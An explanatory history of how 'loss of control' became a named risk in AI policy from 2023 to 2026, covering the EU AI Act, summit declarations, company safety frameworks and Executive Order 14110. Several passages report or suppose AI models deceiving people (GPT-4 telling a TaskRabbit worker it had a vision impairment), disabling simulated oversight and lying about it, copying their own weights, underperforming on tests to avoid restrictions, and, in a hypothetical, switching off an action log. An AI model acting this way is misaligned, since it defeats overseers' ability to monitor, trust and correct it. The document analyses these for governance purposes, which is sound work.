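# How loss of control became a named risk in AI legislation, 2023 to 2026

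## Human oversight in AI law before 2023, and the new concern after ChatGPT

In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI model. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised versions of this concern decades before anyone could build such a model. Between 2023 and 2026 it entered company pledges to governments, summit declarations, a US executive order, the European Union's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and several bills in Congress. These texts differ in wording and legal force. Some require companies to test for the danger, while others only mention it.

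AI law already had rules about human control before 2023, but they concerned decision-level oversight, which is a person's ability to review, override or stop a particular output or decision of an AI system. Two European provisions are examples of such rules.

### Oversight of single decisions

The older provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, as in many ordinary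 transactions, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Whether the rule applies depends on the word "solely". A clerk who approves whatever the computer proposes is involved in the decision but hardly checks it. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has since rewritten its version to address this. Under the new section on *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

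The other provision comes from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the April draft that became the AI Act. It addressed the risks of specific uses of AI, which the Commission sorted into four levels, from minimal to unacceptable. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (2025), calls the Act product safety law at heart, which fits its approach to oversight. While the GDPR gives rights to the person affected, Article 14 of the AI Act requires whoever makes a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

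The adopted version, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseer must be able to do. Overseers must understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting an answer because a machine gave it. They must also be free to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and able to interrupt the system, with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. The 2021 draft already required that overseers be able to understand, override and stop the system, but it asked for full understanding, which legislators changed to proper understanding.

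Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The software gives a woman a low score, and the bank refuses her within a minute. If the bank relies on the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, she can insist that an employee review her file, and she can explain that the missed payment on her record was someone else's error. To make that review useful, Article 14 of the Act requires the software's maker to supply a score the employee can interpret and overrule, and an account of where the system tends to go wrong. If scores suddenly collapse for a whole town, someone at the bank can switch the software off and assess applications by hand.

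This kind of oversight works because the software has one job, so its maker can test it at that job and describe its weak spots. The software also produces one result at a time, and a person can still reverse a refusal the next day. It runs on computers that the bank or its supplier controls, and switching it off is enough to stop it. The main threat to oversight is the overseer's inattention, which is why the article mentions automation bias. The article does not address software that hinders the person overseeing it.

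### What a general-purpose model changes

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for such models. Smuha attributes the later addition of these rules to the rapid spread of generative AI, especially after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

General-purpose models fit the loan-scoring example badly. The same model may draft a letter, write software and, in some bank's product, assess creditworthiness, so its maker cannot list in advance the decisions that a person should be able to overrule. Article 14 ties risk to a system's "intended purpose" and foreseeable misuse, but such a model has no single purpose. Developers also connect these models to tools that let them run code, send messages or place orders over many steps, and a person who checks only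 the final result may never see the step that mattered. A stop button is harder to rely on too, because a trained model consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Anyone with access to the file and suitable computers can start another copy, and so, in principle, can a model with access to both.

The terms that later appear in statutes mostly come from AI research, and the *International AI Safety Report* has the most convenient definitions. Governments launched this review of the science at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the more than 100 experts who contribute to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel.

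Alignment is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers or users intend. It can fail without malice or a mistake in the instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but not afterwards.

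The same work defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. This definition depends only on a system's outputs and their effects, so a legislature can use it without deciding whether a model has intentions or experiences. There is some laboratory evidence of the behaviour. In one set of tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

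Self-replication is a model making working copies of itself, and the legal texts address copying that no human has approved. The evidence of self-replication also comes from staged settings. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server code and weights that researchers had presented as its own. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested two leading models on the steps replication would require. The models did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other steps were uneven. Identity checks at cloud providers were one obstacle.

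The terms readers most easily confuse are capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. The distinction matters to legislative drafters because the two require different evidence. An evaluator can establish a capability by getting the model to perform a task once under good conditions, but a propensity shows up only across many situations, including ones the evaluator did not anticipate. Capability tests can also be unreliable, since in some experiments models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

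### A definition of loss of control

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), delivered in January 2025, gave the definition that many later authors quote. In a loss-of-control scenario, at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The word "anyone's" excludes a case in which thieves steal a model and run it for their own ends, because the thieves control it even though its developer does not.

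The 2026 edition changes the second half of the definition. In its chapter on the subject, regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible", while its glossary keeps the older "no clear path". An event can meet one wording but not the other. If engineers knew how to recover from an incident, but only by shutting down half the world's data centres for a month, the event would meet the new wording and arguably fail the old one. If nobody knew how to recover for a week and then someone found a cheap fix, the event would meet the old wording during that week but not the new one. The older phrase depends on what people know at the time, while the newer one depends on how costly regaining control is, or whether it is possible at all, which they may learn only later. A regulator who has to decide whether an emergency is under way would probably find the older phrase easier to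 apply.

Definitions of loss of control still vary. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer wording and bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which appeared in August, keeps "no clear path". It also covers passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions until nobody exercises real oversight, whereas the chapter in the 2026 edition of Bengio's work covers only the active kind, in which systems undermine control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) found even more variation in the literature. Some researchers mean a sudden breakout from a laboratory, others a slow growth of dependence, and others failures of systems already in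 use. The paper compares the 2025 definition with the one in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which sets a lower threshold.

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require a model to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives it the access to do so, all at the same time. Some experts think extinction is a plausible outcome. Others think that systems will never acquire the capabilities, or that monitoring will catch them. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the models of the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but well below the level such a scenario would require. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, finds "weak plausibility" for the scenarios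 and treats that as enough reason to keep monitoring. Lawmakers had to decide whether to act on evidence of this quality, and in 2023 they had much less of it.

### How the concern reached lawmakers in 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, with a system card, a document on the model's risks. The system card, part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), describes a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ARC placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to find out whether this program, running on a rented cloud server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. ARC also tried the model on smaller tasks, including carrying out a phishing attack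 on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces.

In an episode that became famous, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots). The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes the episode less dramatic, reporting that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit login and suggested hiring a worker.

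ARC found the versions it tested "ineffective" at replicating autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that this finding had limits, since ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. The test therefore did little to settle whether GPT-4 was dangerous, but it gave policymakers something they had lacked, a named ability that an outside body could test for before release, with a result that the developer published.

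The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. One of its rhetorical questions was whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Losing control of civilization is much broader than losing control of a model, and the two senses have been confused ever since. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio. The statement does not explain how extinction would come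 about, so people who feared misuse and people who feared runaway systems could both sign it.

The idea first reached a legislature as something like a rule on 16 May, between the letter and the statement. That day, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). He also wanted models to meet safety standards before release, and gave the example of a test of whether a model could replicate itself and copy itself out of its developer's systems. ARC had run an experiment of that kind, hosted by OpenAI, two months earlier.

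A licensing scheme needs a rule about who must apply. According to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023), Altman wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train such models. He told the senators that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computation that goes into a model, but that he would prefer one based on what a model can do, which is harder.

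That easier option is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on a computer, and legal texts give their thresholds as powers of ten, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A developer can work out the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test. The threshold also spares small firms, since only a few companies can pay for training on that scale. But computation is an indirect measure of ability, and the relationship between the two can change. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation, and Bengio and colleagues note that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A few years after it is set, a threshold may therefore miss some of the most powerful models and cover others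 that have become ordinary.

### Where a phrase sits in a legal text

A phrase about loss of control can serve four different purposes in a legal text, depending on where it appears. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, or in the preamble of a declaration, words such as "evades human control" explain why the text was adopted. A court may use them to interpret the articles that follow, but a company cannot breach a recital.

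When the same words appear in a definition, for instance one that covers any model that could evade human control, they determine who the law applies to. Every obligation in the law then depends on them, and a company that wants to escape the law will begin by arguing that its model doesn't fit the definition.

They can also trigger a duty. A statute might require a developer to assess, before release, whether its model could evade human control, or to notify an agency within a set number of days if it does. A developer that skips the assessment or fails to notify the agency breaks the rule even if no one is harmed.

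In a clause on liability or penalties, "loss of control" describes the harm that the law punishes. Legislators usually add a threshold, a number of deaths or injuries or an amount of damage that must be at stake before the clause applies. A state that sues would have to prove both that the harm met the threshold and that it happened because the model evaded control. This wording favours the company, because the clause does not cover disasters that happen in other ways.

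## Voluntary commitments and summit declarations, July 2023 to May 2024

Governments first described the risk of losing control of AI in non-binding documents. Four appeared within ten months: a list of company promises to the White House, a code of conduct from the G7 countries, and statements from summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. A company or country that ignored one risked little more than embarrassment. The wording still mattered because EU legislators later copied two phrases almost unchanged into a recital of the AI Act.

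### Testing for self-replication

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first commitment in the text published by the White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, concerns red-teaming, which means probing a model as an attacker would to find out what harm it can do. The companies agreed to give "significant attention" in this testing to subjects including weapons, hacking, bias and the "capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'".

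ARC had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and Altman had described this ability to the Senate two months earlier. The promise made testing for it routine at the leading companies, but did not commit them to act on the results. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, pointed out that the companies had not explained how the results would affect a decision to release. A company that found its model could copy itself could still release it without breaking its promise. The companies also promised to publish their safety evaluations, but to disclose results on dangerous capabilities only as far as was responsible.

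The promise covered only major public releases of models more powerful than any then on the market. Limiting it to releases makes sense for misuse by outsiders, who need access to a model to misuse it, but less sense for self-replication, because a model able to copy itself out of its developer's computers could do so before release. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Ee and O'Brien thought it unclear how much force the promises would have without new legislation.

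On 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the G7 governments published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). Its list of risks to test for closely follows the White House list from July, but the item on copying is longer and covers models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

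The three added words extend the item beyond copying. A model that trains a stronger successor has not replicated itself, yet people may end up with a system whose goals no person chose. Read literally, the words also cover routine work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, describes how developers already use models to write training data for other models. The G7 drafters did not limit the item to training that no human has approved.

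The G7 asked for more than the seven companies had promised. Its code called on developers to test models in secure environments at several points in the life cycle and to adopt measures against the risks, so it also applies to unreleased models. But the code had no signatories. It is guidance that organisations "may" endorse, and they are to attend to its list of risks "as appropriate".

### "Issues of control" at Bletchley Park

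The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) on 1 November 2023, at the summit that also commissioned Bengio's scientific review. The declaration attributes substantial risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, to deliberate misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

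"Issues of control" is a softer phrase than "loss of control". It could describe a chatbot that misreads its instructions or a system that nobody can shut down. "Unintended" separates these issues from misuse, but does not specify whether the intent is the developer's, the user's or the public's. The signatories attributed the problem to people not fully understanding what these models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. They did not mention models that resist correction.

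The declaration makes only one request about control. Its signatories encourage developers to be open about how they measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control", though this openness need only be "context-appropriate". The declaration works much like a recital in a law, because it explains why governments are concerned and leaves the duties for later.

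The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which the hosts wrote alone, was blunter than the declaration. It lists "loss of control" among the potential harms that participants found particularly pressing, along with misuse and sudden leaps in capability. Some participants wanted stronger measures than the declaration contained. They suggested that governments put the voluntary commitments on a legal footing, that regulators in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, and that any AI used in critical infrastructure have an infallible off-switch.

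### Two objections and the reply

Critics at the time thought such wording too vague to act on. *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) welcomed the declaration but said that key aspects of alignment "remain under-defined" and that it is exceptionally hard to give safety guarantees for systems that can take many kinds of action in open-ended settings. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, a government cannot check whether a developer has prevented "issues of control relating to alignment", because nobody can specify what the developer should have achieved. He also found that the safety policies several companies had published the week before lacked important detail.

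He also warned that the new focus must not detract from work on bias, unfairness and invasions of privacy, which already affect people through AI systems far less advanced than those at the frontier. Some people at the summit went further and argued that AI's wider effects on society might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. The British chair noted the reply that work on frontier risks and work on existing harms are not mutually exclusive.

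The reply describes the documents fairly. The White House and G7 lists both put bias and discrimination next to self-replication, and the Bletchley declaration addresses fairness and privacy before frontier AI. The reply is less convincing about where officials spend their time. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Bletchley as a distinct shift in policy circles from "AI ethics" to AI safety, which is roughly what the critics feared. At the next summit, the complaint was the opposite. The Korean organisers added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and sceptics objected that this diluted the focus on safety. CSIS saw some merit in that criticism.

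### The Seoul paragraph on evading oversight

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced two intergovernmental texts that people often confuse. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024). On the second, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative backed the more specific *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

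In paragraph 1.4 the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They named three means of evasion: getting round safeguards, for example by turning off the log that records the model's actions; manipulation and deception, which would include giving a false account to an engineer who asks about the log; and "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The word "including" before the list shows that they did not consider it complete.

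Evading oversight is also a lower threshold than loss of control. A model that hides one action from its monitors has evaded oversight, even if its developer can still shut it down within a minute. The paragraph therefore covers events much less severe than a loss of control that no one can reverse.

The preceding paragraph shows why the ministers included "propensity". It covers help with chemical and biological weapons and refers only to capability. A terrorist who wants a weapon already has the intention, so the only question about the model is whether it can help. But a model could escape its overseers' control without any person intending it, so its propensity to try also matters, since a model might be able to escape and never try, or might try often and fail.

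Loss of control would require both the capability and the propensity, but the Seoul paragraph covers a model with either, because the ministers wrote "or". A developer whose model shows a worrying ability therefore cannot avoid the paragraph by saying that the model has behaved well so far, and neither can one whose clumsy model keeps lying to its testers by saying that it is too weak to do harm. The drawback is that the paragraph could cover almost any capable model, since researchers can catch nearly all of them in some deception if they look hard enough.

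The condition about human approval probably applies only to replication, since "conducted" fits that item best. It excludes a test in which researchers tell a model to copy itself. It may also exclude a case in which a thief orders a stolen model to spread, because the ministers did not specify whose approval counts. The classification of loss-of-control scenarios that Bengio published eight months later is wider on this point, and includes systems that somebody designed or instructed to undermine control. The word "explicit" makes the paragraph cover more cases. If a user tells an AI agent to keep a website running whatever happens, and the agent copies itself to a second server as a precaution, the paragraph covers the copying because the user never explicitly approved it.

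The ministers attached no duty to any of this. They noted the importance of collecting more evidence and acknowledged the need to prevent misalignment, for example by preserving the capacity for meaningful human oversight. Their only forward-looking promise was to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

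The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds, which is accurate only if it means that they agreed to work on thresholds, not that they had settled on any. Seventeen months after the French summit of February 2025, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still described a fragmented set of thresholds that companies had produced ad hoc and with little justification.

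### China's signature

China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, although its representatives attended the ministerial session in person. Brazil and Ireland also signed only at Bletchley, but neither is home to a leading developer, and the EU's representative in Seoul took part on behalf of the whole Union. China's absence matters more because its companies and those of the United States lead the field. Both countries support the Bletchley phrase, vague as it is, so officials in either can raise the subject with the other as common ground. The Seoul wording is more precise but does not have China's support.

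The gap weakens thresholds most, because they require developers to stop or pay for safeguards at a certain point, while a developer outside the agreement can continue without doing either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* makes this argument about companies, whose protections are less effective if rivals do not adopt comparable ones.

China's absence is not good evidence that it rejected paragraph 1.4. British officials gave no reason for the absence in their announcement, and reported that China had taken part in that day's discussions on safety. China had also stayed out of the more practical agreement at Bletchley on testing new models before release, for which the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU. The day before the Seoul ministers met, the Chinese developer Zhipu had joined fifteen other companies in a separate pledge.

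### What the companies pledged in Seoul

The companies included Amazon, Google and OpenAI, as well as Mistral in France, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Their pledge, reproduced as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in a database of AI policy documents, filled the main gap in the White House promises by tying test results to decisions. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit, setting thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable and explaining what it would do if a model reached one. If safeguards could not keep a risk below its threshold, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

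The pledge refers to "severe risks" and lets each company choose which ones to cover and where to set the thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". It does not mention loss of control, self-replication or evasion of oversight. The ministers' paragraph did name the risk but required nothing of companies. A company could therefore keep its pledge with a framework that covered only weapons and hacking, and several did.

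Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Six signatories, including Mistral and all three Chinese companies, had published none, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework only for AI that runs on its devices.

Of the twelve frameworks, those of Naver and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, named loss of control as a category of risk. Google DeepMind's used the heading of misalignment, and the start-up Magic's used autonomous replication. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) discussed models that replicate, resist shutdown or undermine safeguards, but it classed these as research topics and reserved its main thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Meta's framework covered only weapons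 and cybersecurity.

The frameworks that do cover the subject show how hard it is to turn into a threshold:

- Magic tested for capability. Its threshold is a model that, "if given access to its own weights and prompted to do so", could fund its own operation through cybercrime and make any number of copies. Because someone prompts the model, the test gives no information on whether it would do this unasked.
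- xAI tried to measure propensity. It uses a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie, and it accepts a model for release if the rate of dishonesty is below one in two. A model that lies under pressure 49 per cent of the time would pass.
- Google DeepMind asks whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that the company can no longer rule out its undermining human control. This comes closest to the Seoul paragraph, but the company calls these levels illustrative.

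### The frameworks in 2026

The phrase "loss of control" has since spread, mostly at companies that had avoided it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its earlier document in 2026, makes loss of control one of three areas of catastrophic risk. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks as in the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI said in its announcement that the second document addresses specific regulatory obligations. The law therefore led OpenAI to adopt a loss of control tier, which the Seoul pledge had not done.

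The older frameworks also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber tests.

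A November 2025 update to Bengio's review, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cited a study that found companies had honoured earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best at marking AI-generated content and worst at securing model weights, which would do most to stop a model from being copied out of a laboratory.

The harshest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies in July. They found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers. They judged the industry's efforts on the most extreme risks, including Meta's new provisions on loss of control, "entirely inadequate". Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework two years after promising one. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause,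 so its grades reflect a demanding standard, but anyone can check whether a framework exists.

According to the same assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul pledge has no exception for competitors, but its signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they publicly explained why. A company can therefore add such an exception, publish its reasons, and claim that it is still keeping the pledge.

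## Executive Order 14110 and its clause on evading human control

An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110*, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for the national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most capable AI models, which it called "dual-use foundation models", report to the government. Evading human control was one of the three dangerous abilities in its definition of these models.

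### The parts of the definition

A model had to meet every part of the definition. Under the first parts, it had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (also called weights), and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to be a model that "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns by predicting missing pieces of raw data, such as the next word in a text, instead of from examples that people have labelled. These parts excluded a loan-scoring program, however much harm it might do.

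The definition's size requirement became outdated fastest. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, pointed this out within nine months of the order in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about eight billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, but only the older model was large enough to meet the definition.

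Under the last part, the model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order's three examples are making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

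The three examples follow the words "such as", so a model could qualify through some other serious risk, and a developer could not avoid the definition by showing that its model was bad at deception. Deleting the third example would have changed little about which models the definition covered, but would have made it harder to argue that loss of control counted as a national security risk.

The third example is also the least clear, because "permitting" leaves open whether the AI system or its user does the evading. A trader who used a model to hide deals from a bank's compliance officers, for instance, would be evading human oversight by obfuscation. NTIA took the clause to mean AI systems that evade control themselves, which is the more natural reading. Even on that reading, the clause covers only evasion by deception or obfuscation, so it would not cover a model that openly copied itself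 to servers its developer could not reach. The ministers who met in Seoul seven months later avoided this gap by listing replication separately from deception.

### Capability instead of harm

The definition requires neither a minimum level of harm nor proof that an accident is likely. This allows the government to ask questions before a model is released, whereas a definition based on harm would mostly help it assign blame afterwards. The disadvantage is that many models that never hurt anyone will qualify.

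The order also specified that a model meets the definition even if its developer supplies it with safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained the reason in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a commentary published three days after the order. Training such a model costs tens of millions of dollars, but modifying it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests may cost a few hundred. If safeguards had counted, a developer could have avoided the definition by adding a protection that a buyer could cheaply remove.

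This reasoning suits weapons and hacking better than loss of control. The safeguards restrain users, but a model that deceives its overseers is a problem even when no user wants it to. The protections that matter there are monitoring, restricted access to the outside world and a reliable way to shut the model down, and the definition mentions none of them. The definition also leaves out a model's propensity to deceive. A model that could deceive its overseers very well if asked would qualify even if it had never done so unprompted, while a weaker model that kept trying and failing probably would not.

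Scharre described the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control alike as "somewhat speculative", but added that the best models of the time already showed early signs of such abilities. His colleague Caleb Withers attributed much of the disagreement over AI regulation to different views of how soon these threats might arrive, which nobody could predict precisely. Given that uncertainty, a capability definition is reasonable if it leads only to reporting, but it would be much harder to justify as the basis for a ban.

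### What companies had to report

The reporting duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, so it could begin before a model existed. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Operators of very large computing clusters also had to report.

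In practice, developers had to report based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and the reason for the requirement was the dangerous abilities the order described. A model trained with only 10^25 operations fell below the reporting threshold, even if it had fooled its overseers in every test.

Officials chose the threshold to cover future systems and leave out existing ones. Scharre noted that, according to leaked information, GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. He also warned that the computation used for large models was doubling roughly every ten months.

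Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about three things:

- their training activities and plans, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to meet safety objectives.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, the order required companies to report the results of tests concerning biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, a model's ability to affect physical or online events through software and tools, and its potential for "self-replication or propagation". Control thus appears in the order as deception in the definition and as self-replication in the reporting duty, without any text connecting the two.

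On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would require companies to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months, and to answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold.

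The proposed rule copied the order's definition, including the words on evading control. The passage on self-replication appears in the explanation that precedes the rule but not in the rule's list of topics, which mentions only the results of "relevant AI red-team testing" and, as a catch-all, other information on safety, reliability or national security risks.

The choice of statute also affected how BIS described the danger. Because the Defense Production Act concerns the industries that supply the military, BIS had to explain why the defence industry needed this information. It argued that unreliable models could cause accidents in military products, and that hostile states or groups might use powerful models against the United States. It put self-replication under the second argument, next to biological weapons, but a model that copies itself because its training went wrong has no hostile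 user, so it fits the argument about accidents better.

### A company above the threshold

If the proposed rule had taken effect, a company planning to start training a model in August with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had to declare the run by 15 April, because the April notice covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent its questions, but with no model to test yet, the company could have answered only about its plans and its security.

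Training ends in November, and the company's testers run two experiments. In the first, they give the model access to its own weights and a rented server and tell it to set up a working copy of itself, which it does. In the second, they tell the model to record all its actions while it works on a difficult task. The model switches the recording off and then tells them it is still on.

The next notice is due on 15 January, after which BIS sends questions about red-team results. The first experiment is plainly relevant, since BIS named self-replication in its explanation of the rule. The second matches the definition's example of evading oversight by deception, but neither the order nor the rule includes it in a list of tests. If BIS asked broadly about red-teaming or safety, the company would have to disclose the result. A company that wanted to withhold it might argue that the test was not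 "relevant".

Under the order's interim wording, companies had to submit the results of tests they had conducted, but the reporting duty did not require them to conduct any. A company that ran no tests would have no bad results to report, so the duty on its own put more careful companies at a disadvantage. The White House commitments partly filled this gap, because seven leading companies had already promised to test for self-replication before major releases.

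After reporting both results, the company could release the model the next day. As Scharre noted, the order did not require approval before deployment, and it left open what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate. The public would not necessarily learn the results either, because BIS would treat the answers as confidential.

### The open-weights report, July 2024

The order also commissioned a report from NTIA on models whose weights anyone can download. Control is an obvious concern with such models because a developer cannot recall a published file or switch off copies running on other people's computers. NTIA collected 332 public comments and repeated the order's definition in full in the report's glossary, but it dealt with the clause on control in an endnote, as an "as-yet speculative risk".

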